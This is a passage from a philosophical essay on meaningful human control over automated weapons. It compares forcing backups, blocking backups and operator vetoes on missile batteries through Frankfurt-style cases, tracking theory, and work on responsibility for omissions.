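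Suppose the base commander installed the forcing backup because an earlier crew had frozen during an attack. He wants the battery to fire at anything the software classifies as an incoming missile, knows how often the software is wrong, and accepts responsibility for the result. If the operator refuses to fire, the backup will fire anyway, in line with his reasons rather than hers. Taken literally, the theory may well place the battery under meaningful human control, and the three-step argument shows only that the *operator* lacks it. The tracking condition leaves open the moral question of whether the commander's reasons are the relevant ones, as its authors acknowledge.

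The backup reflects the commander's reasons at the time he installed it. Suppose he later learns that an approaching friendly aircraft has a damaged transponder and looks like a missile on radar. He now has an excellent reason to want the operator's refusal to count, but the backup will launch anyway. A careful designer could have included an exception for damaged transponders, but only by anticipating the problem. Tracking requires the weapon's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. The commander's current reasons can still affect what the weapon does if he can switch the backup off in time, but otherwise the weapon will follow his earlier instruction.

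*Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers* describes a case of this inability to revise. John can form any intention he likes, but a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that can stop him from changing it. He decides to go for a boat ride, notices that the boat is leaking oil, and tries to change his mind, but the neuroscientist prevents him. Later John finds a better way to save the fish from the oil, and this time the neuroscientist lets him switch plans. The paper concludes that John is not morally competent enough to be fairly held to moral requirements, even though things turned out well.

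A follower of Frankfurt might object that the neuroscientist did nothing when John switched plans. But the neuroscientist had already intervened once, so the example does not show that an idle device alone makes John incompetent. It still makes it plausible that deciding freely at the start is not enough if one cannot respond to what happens afterwards. A commander who cannot recall his own backup is in a similar position regarding the battery, although nothing is wrong with his mind.

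Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later refined the tracking condition by arranging reasons on a scale of proximity. Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises this refinement in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. A driver steers right because she intends to leave the motorway, and also because she wants to get home, sleep early and do well at work the next day. The intention to steer right is proximal, and the plans behind it are more distal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want a system to respond to both kinds of reason. A forcing backup brings the two into conflict, because the operator's proximal intention is to hold fire, while her distal aim, which she shares with the commander, is to protect the base.

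Veluwenkamp objects that intentions and plans are not reasons. He distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. He argues that tracking should concern normative reasons, because what matters in theories of responsibility is whether people can respond to *good* reasons. A drug addict can act on her desires but not on the facts that count against taking the drug.

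This makes a large difference to the forcing backup. If the operator wrongly decides not to fire at a real missile, a backup that launches anyway responds to the normative reasons better than she does. If the supposed missile is an aircraft full of evacuees, a launch fails to track the reasons even if the operator, the commander and the designer all intended it. Tracking then mostly measures whether the battery makes the right decision. An accurate enough battery could satisfy the tracking condition with nobody at the console, so it is doubtful that tracking alone can explain what is *human* about human control.

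Veluwenkamp reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Some supporters of the theory use tracking to work out who is responsible. Calvert and colleagues, whom he quotes, held drivers fully responsible to the extent that a vehicle responds to their intentions. But on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all normative reasons are agent-neutral, which means that any fact that is a reason for the operator is equally a reason for the commander and the designer. No reasons then belong to the operator in particular, so knowing which reasons the battery tracks cannot identify the responsible person. Of the solutions he considers, Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine responsibility.

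In that version of the theory, tracking is a test of whether a backup would do the right thing, but somebody still has to identify the people who understood the backup and accepted responsibility for it. If the backup is secret, the operator will not be one of them.

### Whether an idle device changes what a person can do

So far, we have assumed that the operator keeps all her own capacities and that only the battery's behaviour is in doubt. Neil Levy denies that we are entitled to this assumption. His argument uses a device that *gives* someone a capacity without ever operating. *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual* (Cova 2014) sets out the example.

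Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well but has a pathological fear of deep water and would panic if she attempted a rescue. She knows about the phobia but underestimates it, so she wrongly thinks she could succeed. If she doesn't try, she deserves blame for not trying, but she is not responsible for the child's death, because she could not have prevented it. In a second version, Jillian has a chip in her brain that she doesn't know about. If she decided to attempt the rescue, a neurosurgeon would use the chip to dampen her fear. Again she doesn't try, and the chip never operates. This time she seems responsible for the death, because she would have saved the child if she had tried.

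The idle chip has apparently given Jillian an ability. In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy argues that we then have no reason to assume an idle device cannot take an ability away, and no principled reason to count the helpful device and ignore Frankfurt's. He thinks people ignore Frankfurt's device because they wrongly believe that a person's mental capacities depend only on what is inside her. Anyone who follows Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven in treating equipment as part of human decision-making will find this argument hard to dismiss.

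One of Cova's two replies is that Jillian may have gained a possibility and not an ability. If she carried a potion that suppressed her phobia, she wouldn't be able to rescue anyone until she drank it, but the rescue would already be possible for her. This matters because Jillian is accused of *failing* to save a child, and whether someone counts as failing to do that depends on whether they could have done it. Whether someone votes or steals usually depends only on what actually happens. So an idle device can affect responsibility for omissions without affecting responsibility for ordinary actions.

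Cova also replies that Frankfurt's conclusion does not need the premise Levy attacks. Frankfurt compares Jones with Black standing by to Jones without Black, which Cova calls the indirect argument. In the direct argument, we consider only Jones with Black standing by, judge that he is responsible, and note that he could not have done otherwise. If Black's presence has removed some ability, our judgment shows that responsibility did not require that ability.

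Cova gave 200 Americans recruited online a story by Miller and Feltz to test whether people make this judgment directly. In the story, a security guard decides on his own to steal a car at midnight, but a device in his brain would have caused the same decision if he had not made it himself. Cova analysed the answers of the 179 participants who agreed that the guard could not have done otherwise, and 163 of them (91 per cent) held him morally responsible. Fewer than half reported comparing the story with one that had no device, and 89 per cent of those who made no comparison held him responsible. When they explained their answers, nearly all said that he had made a choice or acted on his own.

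This is decent evidence that people do not need Frankfurt's comparison to blame the guard. It is weaker evidence about the operator, because Cova asked about responsibility for a theft, and someone could blame the guard while denying that he had control over whether the car went missing. In the first reply, Cova also accepts that a Frankfurt device removes the *possibility* of doing otherwise. He needs to show only that the agent stays responsible without it. But people under attack depend on the human fail-safe having the possibility of stopping the attack, and she can lose that while keeping her ability to judge targets.

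A backup might instead serve the operator's own judgment. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden 2018) concerns akrasia, or weakness of will, which is acting against one's own best judgment. A forcing backup could be designed to launch only if the operator had concluded that she ought to fire but could not bring herself to press the button. It would never override a considered refusal, and she might have asked for it herself. Such a backup looks much less like a loss of control than the ordinary forcing backup does.

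Ovenden uses a counterexample to argue that an agent can act intentionally, through a process that responds to reasons and that she has taken responsibility for, without guiding what she does. If so, even if the operator consented to the backup and it responded correctly to reasons, that would not be enough to make its launch hers. It would also be difficult in practice for the software to distinguish weakness of will from a last-minute doubt about killing somebody, and the doubt may be the better judgment.

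### Forcing and blocking compared

Most people will object less to a blocking backup than to a forcing one. With a forcing backup, either the operator or the software can make the battery fire. With a blocking backup, the battery fires only if the operator decides to fire and the software does not block the launch. When the operator and the software agree, the two designs produce the same result.

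To illustrate the effect on errors, suppose that the operator would wrongly fire at 2 per cent of harmless tracks, that the software would wrongly classify 3 per cent of them as hostile, and that their errors are independent.

- With the forcing backup, the chance of a wrongful launch at a harmless track is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9 per cent.
- With the blocking backup, it is 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06 per cent.

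The forcing backup does better against real missiles. If the operator would miss 2 per cent and the software 3 per cent, the forcing backup lets through 0.06 per cent and the blocking backup about 4.9 per cent. These figures assume that the errors are independent. In practice the operator and the software see the same radar data, so the gap between the designs would be smaller. A blocking backup that blocks a launch only when it positively identifies an airliner would prevent fewer wrongful launches but let fewer missiles through.

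Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to serve as a fail-safe against unlawful harm, to keep somebody accountable, and to leave life-and-death decisions to a moral agent. The blocking backup is the better fail-safe because it adds a second check on attacks and still lets the operator refuse them. The forcing backup can protect people at the base when an operator freezes, but this is a different kind of safety from preventing unlawful harm.

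The two designs differ more in accountability when the backup acts than when it stays idle. If it stays idle, both operators decided to fire and can answer for that decision. If the forcing backup launches, the operator had refused to fire and people may be dead, so investigators have to look for whoever installed the backup. If the blocking backup acts, the operator had attempted an attack, but the airliner is safe. The operator may have a great deal to answer for, but no one has died in an attack that nobody at the console chose.

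Both designs leave the decision to a moral agent if we consider only what actually happened, but the forcing backup fails this requirement if we consider the whole design, because it would let a machine kill against a human's considered refusal. Under a blocking backup, the weapon kills only if a human has decided to fire it, but the machine's decisions can still lead to deaths. If it mistakes an incoming missile for an airliner and withholds the interceptor, the people under the missile may die because software overruled a human.

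This possibility suggests that the preference for blocking backups may really be a preference for their results. People may mind losing an option less when that option is shooting down an airliner. We can separate the structure of a backup from the value of its outcome by supposing that the outcomes are reversed. An enemy has tampered with the blocking backup so that it now protects the enemy's missiles, and the forcing backup has become so accurate that it overrides only mistaken refusals.

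The tampered blocking backup has disastrous results, and the operator has lost control of her battery in an obvious sense, but every attack still requires a human decision. The accurate forcing backup has excellent results, but it lets the battery attack without such a decision. This difference between the designs holds whether the results are good or bad. If meaningful human control means control over *attacks*, as Article 36 first proposed, only the blocking backup preserves it. If it means control over the *weapon*, including the power to use it in defence, both backups reduce it.

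Giving priority to control over attacks still requires a value judgment. The likely justification is that wrongly killing people is usually worse than wrongly failing to shoot, or at least that the law treats it more strictly. This is plausible for most weapons but less obvious for a battery whose main job is to intercept missiles, because holding fire can be the deadlier mistake.

### A blocking backup in fighter aircraft

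The US Air Force has used a blocking backup for more than a decade, though to prevent crashes rather than to control targeting. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. The Air Force Research Laboratory calls this the most common cause of aircraft losses and deaths in fighters.

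The software locates the aircraft by satellite and inertial navigation and compares its position with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system builds a profile of the highest points ahead while constantly calculating the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery. If that path is about to touch the profile, the system takes over and flies the recovery. It does this only at the last instant, so the pilot can fly low for as long as it is safe. According to Asia Times, it returns control at a safe altitude.

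In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for fighters. If those fly-ups were independent and representative, the true failure rate was probably below about 0.2 per cent. By 2016 the Air Force had installed the system on more than 600 F-16s and counted four saves. DefenceTalk reported an early forecast that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16. A later tally by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reproduced by Defence Blog, had already reached 10 pilots and nine aircraft. Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tested the system, recounts that it saved a foreign trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*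 (2026) shows that the Air Force was still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026.

These figures come from the service that flies the system and the company that makes it, and they count saves but not unwanted recoveries. Still, they are good evidence that a backup can avoid interfering on ordinary flights and work when the pilot needs it. On an ordinary flight the software calculates but does not steer, so removing it would not change the flight path, unless the pilot flies more boldly because she knows it is there.

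Auto GCAS is not a strict Frankfurt device, because the pilot knows about it and can override it. A pilot determined to hit the ground still could. The pilot's override limits the damage if the software is wrong, or if a sudden climb would expose the aircraft to enemy fire. Whether the system counts as blocking or forcing depends on the description, since it blocks a collision by forcing a climb. Few people would call this a loss of control, presumably because the pilot almost always wants to avoid the collision. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, the system overrides her present input on the stick to serve her more distal aim of getting home.

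A backup that blocks fire on the wrong targets would be much harder to get right than one that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. The ground is mapped and doesn't move, and hardly any pilot wants to fly into it. An airliner on a scheduled route with a working transponder is fairly close to being as easy to identify, so a backup that withholds fire from such aircraft might work about as well as ground-collision avoidance. But whether a person is a civilian, or a civilian who has taken up arms, depends on what the person is doing and why. A terrain database doesn't contain that information, and the software could easily disagree with the operator when the operator is right.

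## When the weapon fires unless the operator intervenes

With a forcing or blocking backup, the operator corresponds to Jones and the software to Black. When the weapon fires by default, the roles are reversed. The battery selects the missile as its target and launches the interceptor while the operator stands by. She would have intervened if it had selected the airliner.

The analogy with Frankfurt's story isn't exact. Black would have forced Jones to act, whereas an operator with a veto can only stop the battery from acting, which makes her a human version of the blocking backup. Jones also answers for his act even if Black contributes nothing to it, but the battery is not a moral agent that could answer for a default launch to which the operator contributes nothing. Anyone who thinks a human controls this attack has to show that standing by is a way of controlling it, or that someone else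 controls it, perhaps the commander who switched the battery on.

### When silence means "fire"

The US Navy's Phalanx gun has an automatic mode in which its radar searches for incoming missiles and the system picks out threats, aims and fires without an order, though the crew can make it hold fire. In January 2024, according to US officials, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx in the Red Sea to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers that distance in under seven seconds. News reports at the time did not make clear whether the gun was in automatic mode, or whether anybody considered stopping it. The philosopher Wood (2026) notes that anti-missile systems, and the active protection systems that shield vehicles from incoming fire, often need nobody in or on the loop.

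If the operator always decides in time, a veto gives the same results as requiring her to approve each launch. Either way, the battery fires only at targets that she and the software both accept. If she hasn't decided in time, the battery fires under a veto but not under the approval rule. As in the earlier invented example, suppose the software gets 3 per cent of tracks wrong, the operator gets 2 per cent wrong, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that the software proposes the targets and that she sometimes decides in time on only half of them.

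| Design | How often she decides in time | Harmless tracks fired on | Missiles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval needed | Always | 0.06% | 4.9% |
| Veto | Always | 0.06% | 4.9% |
| Approval needed | Half the time | 0.03% | 52.5% |
| Veto | Half the time | 1.5% | 4.0% |

With a veto, the weapon follows the software's choice whenever the operator doesn't decide in time. This suits a ship under missile attack, because a rule requiring approval would let more than half of the missiles through. But a veto is a poor choice for a weapon that mostly encounters harmless vehicles, because it would allow about fifty times as many wrongful launches as an approval rule. How often real operators decide in time has to be measured, but the default determines whether their delays lead to wrongful launches or to failures to fire when needed.

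### Standing by as a form of control

Frankfurt himself argued that a person can control something by standing ready to intervene. In a 1978 article, *The Problem of Action*, he asked what distinguishes the things a person does from mere movements of her body. The usual answer was that an action is a movement caused by the person's own beliefs and desires. But beliefs and desires can cause a movement in the wrong way. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope and is so unnerved by this thought that he loses his grip. His desire caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally. Di Nucci (2013) argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that control is missing in such cases, and recommends Frankfurt's alternative, which makes control part of what an action is.

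Frankfurt called this kind of control "guidance." He described a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is content with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt held that the driver still guides the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Di Nucci calls guidance a passive form of control, since a person can be in control of something without doing anything to control it.

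Frankfurt's guidance differs from Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, despite the similar name. Fischer's driver guides his car even though its steering has a hidden fault, but Frankfurt's driver must be able to change what the car does to count as guiding it. If a hidden fault had disabled his brakes and steering, he would be prepared to intervene but unable to, and the car would not be under his guidance.

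The operator with the working veto meets both of Frankfurt's requirements, while the operator with the failed veto meets only the first because her command link is dead. Frankfurt's 1978 view explains why the two operators differ even though neither touches the controls.

But the driver can brake, steer or speed up, while an operator with a veto can only abort the engagement. Frankfurt wrote that when something guides behaviour, it stands ready to make adjustments that tend to ensure the behaviour is *accomplished*. An abort button can't help an engagement succeed. If the missile swerves, the battery corrects the interceptor's course. Frankfurt distinguished behaviour that a person guides from behaviour that some other mechanism guides, and by this definition the interceptor's behaviour seems to be the second kind.

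A defender of the veto could reply that the operator guides the defence of the base, and corrects it by pressing "abort" when it is about to go wrong. This reply is stronger if she can then do something else, such as take over and fire at a different track.

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers another reason to count standing by as control. Economists often explain behaviour by self-interest, yet people mostly seem to act from habit or principle without working out what they stand to gain. Pettit suggests that self-interest can still control their behaviour *virtually*. They don't think about their interests while their habits serve them tolerably well, but they would notice and reconsider if a habit harmed those interests enough. *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, which discusses Pettit's theory, makes the related claim that a social rule can govern a practice that diverges from it.

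In the same way, an operator's judgement might virtually control a battery if she would intervene whenever it strayed from what she would allow. Her judgement would explain why the battery's attacks reliably stay within limits she accepts, but the software, not her judgement, would explain why it fired at a particular missile. This control over the pattern of attacks is valuable, but it doesn't by itself make any one attack attributable to her.

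In one of Frankfurt's later examples, which Greenspan describes as a "dormant addiction", a man takes a drug because he likes its effects, unaware that he is addicted and that the addiction would have made him take it anyway. If standing ready is enough for control, the addiction controls his drug-taking, even though on this occasion he took the drug for his own reasons and the addiction played no part. Virtual control is therefore compatible with someone or something else performing the action, as the battery does in a default launch.

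### Frankfurt against Frankfurt

Frankfurt's 1969 argument treats a circumstance as irrelevant to responsibility if removing it would not change what happened or why. If we remove an operator who has a working veto but does not use it, the battery still launches the same interceptor at the same moment. By this test, she seems to have contributed nothing to the launch, however attentively she was watching.

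Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, claims that the 1969 argument and the 1978 view of guidance are incompatible. His main argument concerns a version of the story in which Black wants Jones to kill Smith:

1. To show that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, Frankfurt needs Jones to kill Smith even if Black intervenes.
2. If Black intervened, he would be running Jones's brain, and Jones could not stop or adjust his own movements.
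3. On the 1978 view, movements that a person does not guide are not his actions. So if anybody killed Smith in that case, it would be Black.
4. Frankfurt has therefore not shown that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, and the principle of alternative possibilities survives.

Di Nucci rejects the objection that Black could intervene more lightly, like a passenger who grabs the wheel just long enough to make the car take an exit and then lets the driver carry on. He argues that Jones was not going to kill Smith, so he would turn back as soon as he could. Black would have to keep correcting him, and so Black would be the one in control.

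The last step is the most doubtful. Not killing Smith isn't the same as avoiding killing him, since avoiding it suggests that the matter was up to Jones. Di Nucci has argued both sides of this question, and in a reply to Larvor defends Frankfurt's example by arguing that Jones does not avoid killing Smith, because it isn't up to Jones whether Black intervenes.

A footnote in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* matters more for the veto. In it, Di Nucci suggests that, on the guidance view, Black takes part even when he stays idle, because he can still intervene in, correct or inhibit what Jones does. If that is right, the operator with the working veto would also be a participant in the launch on the 1978 view, although the 1969 argument would make her a bystander.

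The two views conflict less over the veto than this suggests, because imagining the operator absent is different from imagining that she had made the opposite decision.

| Who stands by | If we remove them | If they decide to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Jones kills Smith. | Smith still dies, by Jones's hands. |
| Operator with a working veto | The interceptor launches. | The interceptor stays in its launcher. |
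| Operator with a failed veto | The interceptor launches. | The interceptor still launches. |

Frankfurt's Black can guarantee the killing but can't prevent it. The 1969 argument shows at most that someone with only that power adds nothing when he stays idle. It doesn't follow that someone who could have stopped the launch adds nothing. Anyone who relied only on the removal test would have to say that the operator has the same control whether or not her command link works, which is very hard to believe.

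The removal test may not show that the attack would have happened without the supervisor. Suppose the commander would never have switched on automatic firing without a supervisor at the console. Removing her would then also prevent the launch, so her presence helps to explain the attack, but only because it persuaded the commander to allow it.

Being able to stop a launch is not enough for control. An electrician working beside the battery's generator could also stop it by cutting the power, but he doesn't control the attack if he doesn't know it is happening. Frankfurt's coasting driver has to be prepared to intervene "if necessary", so he has to be able to tell when it is necessary. The operator likewise needs enough time and information to judge whether to intervene.

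### What Miller requires of an override

Seumas Miller, a philosopher who works on military and police ethics, builds his account of on-the-loop weapons around this requirement. Miller (2025) treats an override as a kind of "meta control", in which a human controls whether the machine stays in control. It has four features:

- The operator can shut the weapon down.
- She can replace machine control with human control, for example if the weapon goes haywire.
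- The weapon performs much worse under human control in the fighting for which its designers intended it. It may be far better at destroying enemy combatants when the machine controls it, but also more likely to harm civilians where many are present.
- Shutting it down leaves her side no worse off than if nobody had activated machine control.

An abort button alone provides the first feature but not the second, so the working veto is an override in Miller's full sense only if the operator can also fire the battery herself. The last feature is also demanding, though less obviously, because a captain who trusts an automatic gun may sail closer to the enemy than he otherwise would. Shutting the gun down would then leave his ship in more danger than if it had never had one.

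Miller holds that human control, unlike machine control, requires an ability to do otherwise. Followers of Frankfurt would dispute this as a general claim, but it is harder to dispute for an override, because an override gives the operator little more than the power to change the outcome.

On the policy question, Miller would prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop, and he reserves the word "autonomous" for them. He prefers a human in the loop wherever such a weapon can do the job, but assumes that in some fighting only an on-the-loop weapon can. In every on-the-loop weapon he discusses, humans decide in advance what the weapon may attack, the machine selects targets within those limits, and the attack follows automatically after a delay that allows for an override. The commanders who choose to deploy the weapon are jointly responsible for that choice. He then distinguishes three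 kinds of weapon by what the override allows. (His text sometimes describes the second and third as "in-the-loop", although the context makes clear that he means "on-the-loop".)

In the most favourable kind, the analyst, the operator and the commander can override every target selection and every use of force, and have enough time and information to make "morally informed, reasonably reliable judgements" about whether to do so. Miller regards this as permissible in principle and raises no special dilemma about it.

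A second kind of weapon defends against so many attackers that no human could select and engage them one by one. The operator can still call off the whole response, just before it begins or at any point during it. Miller imagines a warship defending itself against a squadron of crewed aircraft, with no civilians in the area. He does not think morality requires a separate judgement about each aircraft, but he sees a dilemma. Without the weapon the ship has no defence, and with it the ship may shoot down an ally's aircraft. He concludes that commanders could be justified in using the weapon, depending on the likely outcomes and what is at stake. The operator is morally responsible if she fails to override when she should, or overrides when she shouldn't.

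The third kind of weapon is used against a single attacker, such as a suicide bomber carrying a massively destructive bomb towards a city. Someone could press the button in time, but could not make an informed judgement first. Here Miller thinks morality does require such a judgement, because firing on the attacker would probably kill a significant number of civilians nearby. But he allows that using the weapon could be justified if the bomb would otherwise kill a massive number of people. He calls this dilemma more acute, and says that the right answer, if there is one, could vary with the setting.

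The stakes would have to be very high, since Miller stipulates that the machine is unlikely to have selected the right target. If it were right one time in ten, and each attack killed 20 civilians, attacking would save lives on average only if the bomb would otherwise have killed more than 200 people. Even then, many people would think it wrong for a soldier to attack something that was probably not a bomber.

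Miller's verdict on this last kind is hard to reconcile with his ban on weapons that nobody can override. An operator who cannot judge whether to press the override button is hardly better off than one who has no button. If the weapon is justified anyway, the justification must come from the stakes and the commanders' decision to deploy it, and both could be the same for a weapon without an override. Miller says it is very difficult to see why anyone would design an out-of-the-loop weapon when they could include an override. A military designer might answer that an override needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam.

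### Control by whoever deploys the weapon

If the commander's decision does most of the work in the hardest cases, it may be where the control lies in the others too. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defends a view of this sort against the argument that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does because nobody controls it. On his definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

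- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give the order, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, with no communication during the mission. The drone finds a target and bombs it. By this definition, the commander did not control whether the drone bombed *that* target, because in similar situations the drone would have bombed another one or none. But he did control whether there was a risk of the drone bombing anything at all, a more general outcome that Himmelreich calls probabilistic.

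Himmelreich compares this to a killer who switches on a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but that would not lead anyone to excuse him. Good intentions do not remove responsibility either. If the head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt in which a ranger and the injured climber both die, she has to answer for taking the risk, even if she is not to blame.

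This convincingly answers the claim that the commander controls nothing, but it gives him control over rather little. The outcome he controls is that the drone is out there and either bombs something or doesn't, which is close to controlling whether he deployed it. Himmelreich accepts that, strictly speaking, the commander is not responsible for the particular bombing, and leaves open how improbable an event can be and still count as part of the risk the commander controlled.

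Wood argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can intervene after launch, as long as it extends the will of the person who deploys it. He borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. In his view, control depends on humans being in the policy loop.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it out only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. They can also limit its range, explosive power and active time, and require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks. Each limit narrows what the weapon might do. Wood compares a user whose weapon still hits a bulldozer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from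 which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier controls the grenade but not everything that results from throwing it.

Wood's argument assumes that users act in good faith, understand the weapon's limits, and do not let it learn new behaviour during a mission. He grants that precautions must increase with the time and distance between release and impact. A grenade explodes within seconds, but an autonomous weapon may search for an hour, during which the user may learn that a convoy of bulldozers has set out to clear a road after dark. The weapon will still carry out his original intention, although he now wants something else. The commander who could not recall his forcing backup had the same problem. A veto would solve it only while the link worked and somebody was watching.

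Wood worries more about systems to which people *offload* their will, such as software that recommends targets but leaves the final choice to a human. Because the recommendation comes first and seems better informed than the human's own judgment, the human may simply defer to it, and Wood thinks that someone who does this has no meaningful control. The point also fits vetoes well, though Wood does not apply it to them. The battery shows the operator its classification and starts a countdown, and she can agree by doing nothing. The same weapon could therefore extend the will of the commander who set its limits while the operator who supervises it offloads her will to it.

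### Whether a veto adds control or only a safeguard

By Himmelreich's definition, a working veto adds control. If we count pressing "abort" as an order, the interceptor stays in its launcher whenever the operator presses it and, assuming the battery is reliable, launches whenever she does not. So she controls whether this particular launch happens, while a commander who switched the battery on and walked away would control only the risk of a launch. The veto also takes some control from the commander, because his order to defend the base no longer guarantees a launch, even against a real missile.

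The definition is too broad, though, because it sets no requirement for how she decides. An operator who pressed "abort" whenever a coin landed heads would meet it. Himmelreich treats what a person knows as a separate condition for responsibility, which is reasonable for his purpose, but *meaningful* control presumably has to include that condition.

One way to separate control from a mere safeguard is to imagine replacing a battery's operator with software that would veto exactly the same launches. If human control matters only as a fail-safe against unlawful harm, nothing is lost, and the operator's veto was a safeguard like any other. If human control matters because a moral agent should decide who dies, the replacement loses something only if the operator had considered the launch and judged that it should go ahead. If she was looking at another screen, replacing her would lose nothing.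 Whether she would then be to blame for a bad launch depends on more than control.

The answer therefore varies across Miller's cases. An operator who can and does judge every engagement controls each attack, even though the machine begins it. On the warship, the operator controls whether the ship defends itself automatically, but whoever set the limits controls which aircraft it shoots at. Against the lone bomber, her veto may not even be a good safeguard. If she cannot tell a right launch from a wrong one and aborts one in ten at random, she prevents a tenth of the wrongful attacks but also lets through a tenth of the bombers the weapon would have stopped.

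## Responsibility for not intervening

An operator who lets a default engagement proceed does not launch anything, so if she is responsible for the result, it is because she failed to intervene. People are often responsible for omissions. Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, gives the example of a gardener who fails to water a plant, which most people would say caused the plant to die. But Frankfurt's Jones acts, and some philosophers who agree with Frankfurt about Jones think that responsibility for omissions has stricter conditions.

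Suppose the "missile" on the screen is the aircraft full of evacuees, and its speed and height would have made a careful operator press "abort". This operator is careless and lets the countdown run. The passengers die whether the veto works or has failed, but she could have saved them only with the working veto. With the failed veto, the command link is dead, although she believes it works. She might be responsible for not trying to stop the launch, for not stopping it, and for the deaths, and one can accept some of these charges while rejecting others.

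### Sharks and the dead link

In Fischer and Ravizza's case "Sharks", John sees a child struggling in the sea and believes the child will drown unless he helps. He decides not to bother and watches the child drown. John doesn't know that sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer 1997) holds that John may be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

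Fischer also discusses a case from Alison McIntyre that is closer to a weapon with a faulty veto. A forest ranger ought to start a backfire to stop an advancing fire, but he is too lazy. He doesn't know that his truck's fuel tank has leaked empty and his matches are soaked, so he could not have started one anyway. McIntyre and Fischer agree that he is not responsible for failing to stop the fire.

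Such verdicts support a principle that Peter van Inwagen proposed in 1978, which gives a short argument about the failed veto:

1. A person is responsible for not doing something only if she could have done it.
2. With a dead command link, the operator could not have stopped the launch.
3. So she is not responsible for not stopping it.

The argument does not excuse her for not trying, because she could have pressed the button.

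If van Inwagen is right about omissions and Frankfurt is right about acts, responsibility for omissions and responsibility for acts follow different rules. Suppose an operator carelessly fires at the same aircraft, and the forcing backup would have launched the interceptor if she had refused. On these views, she is responsible for firing at it, while the operator with the dead link is responsible only for not trying to stop the launch. Yet both carelessly misread the same track, and neither could have saved anyone.

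The design of the console can make this difference look arbitrary. Suppose a battery fires unless the operator holds down a key. Letting go of the key seems to be an act, while no longer holding it seems to be an omission. Cyr (2016), in *Moral responsibility for actions and omissions*, argues that an omission can be identical to an action, and that in some of these cases the asymmetry leads to a contradiction, because responsibility for the same behaviour would both require an alternative and not require one. A defender could reply that letting go and not holding are different things, since someone who never touched the key isn't holding it either. But this is a weak reason to judge two operators by different rules. *Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions* (2021) also rejects the asymmetry, with an argument that makes no assumptions about what omissions are.

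### When the obstacle would prevent the decision

The ability principle is harder to defend when the obstacle would have stopped John from *deciding* to help. *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* (Clarke 2011) describes such a case, called "Sloth". The water is safe, but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would have prevented him from deciding to save the child if he had seriously considered it. John never considers it, so the monitor does nothing. Clarke and Fischer both judge that John can be responsible for not saving the child, even though he could not have done so. If they are right, the ability principle is false.

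A weapon could have a similar obstacle. Suppose the operator's button works, but software tracks her eye movements. If she had begun to doubt the classification, the software would have displayed false data convincing enough to end her doubt. She never doubts it, so the software never shows the false data.

Fischer once defended an asymmetry between acts and omissions with Ravizza, but his 1997 article replaces it with a single requirement of guidance control. For an omission with effects in the outside world, this has two parts:

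- The person's behaviour must come from her own reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer looks at whatever produced the thing she did instead, such as John's walking along the beach.
- The outcome must be sensitive to her behaviour. If she had moved differently, and no event that in fact stayed idle had started a new chain of causes, the outcome would have been different.

In "Sharks", John fails the second part, because the child would have drowned even if he had swum out. In "Sloth", he meets both parts, because the mechanism that produced his behaviour does not include the monitor and the water was safe. The operator with the dead link fails the second part, as John does in "Sharks".

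This second part gives odd results when an obstacle would appear only if the agent acted differently. In "Penned-In Sharks", a bad man has trapped the sharks and would release them if anyone attempted a rescue. Fischer and Ravizza hold John responsible for not saving the child, because their test assumes the gate stays shut. Clarke objects that John would have died just as surely as in the original case. Clarke also argues that it shouldn't matter whether a man would have opened the gate or an excited shark would have rammed it.

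Clarke's "Baited Sharks" raises the opposite problem. The sharks are loose, but a marine biologist would have lured them away if John had started swimming. Because she never acted, Fischer and Ravizza's test seems to exclude her and imply that John is not responsible, although he would have succeeded if he had tried.

Both objections also apply to weapons. A command link might work until somebody presses "abort" and then fail, or it might be dead but have a technician ready to reconnect it at once. Whether the operator could have helped the passengers depends on what would have happened after she pressed the button, so a test that leaves out everything that would act only then is a poor guide.

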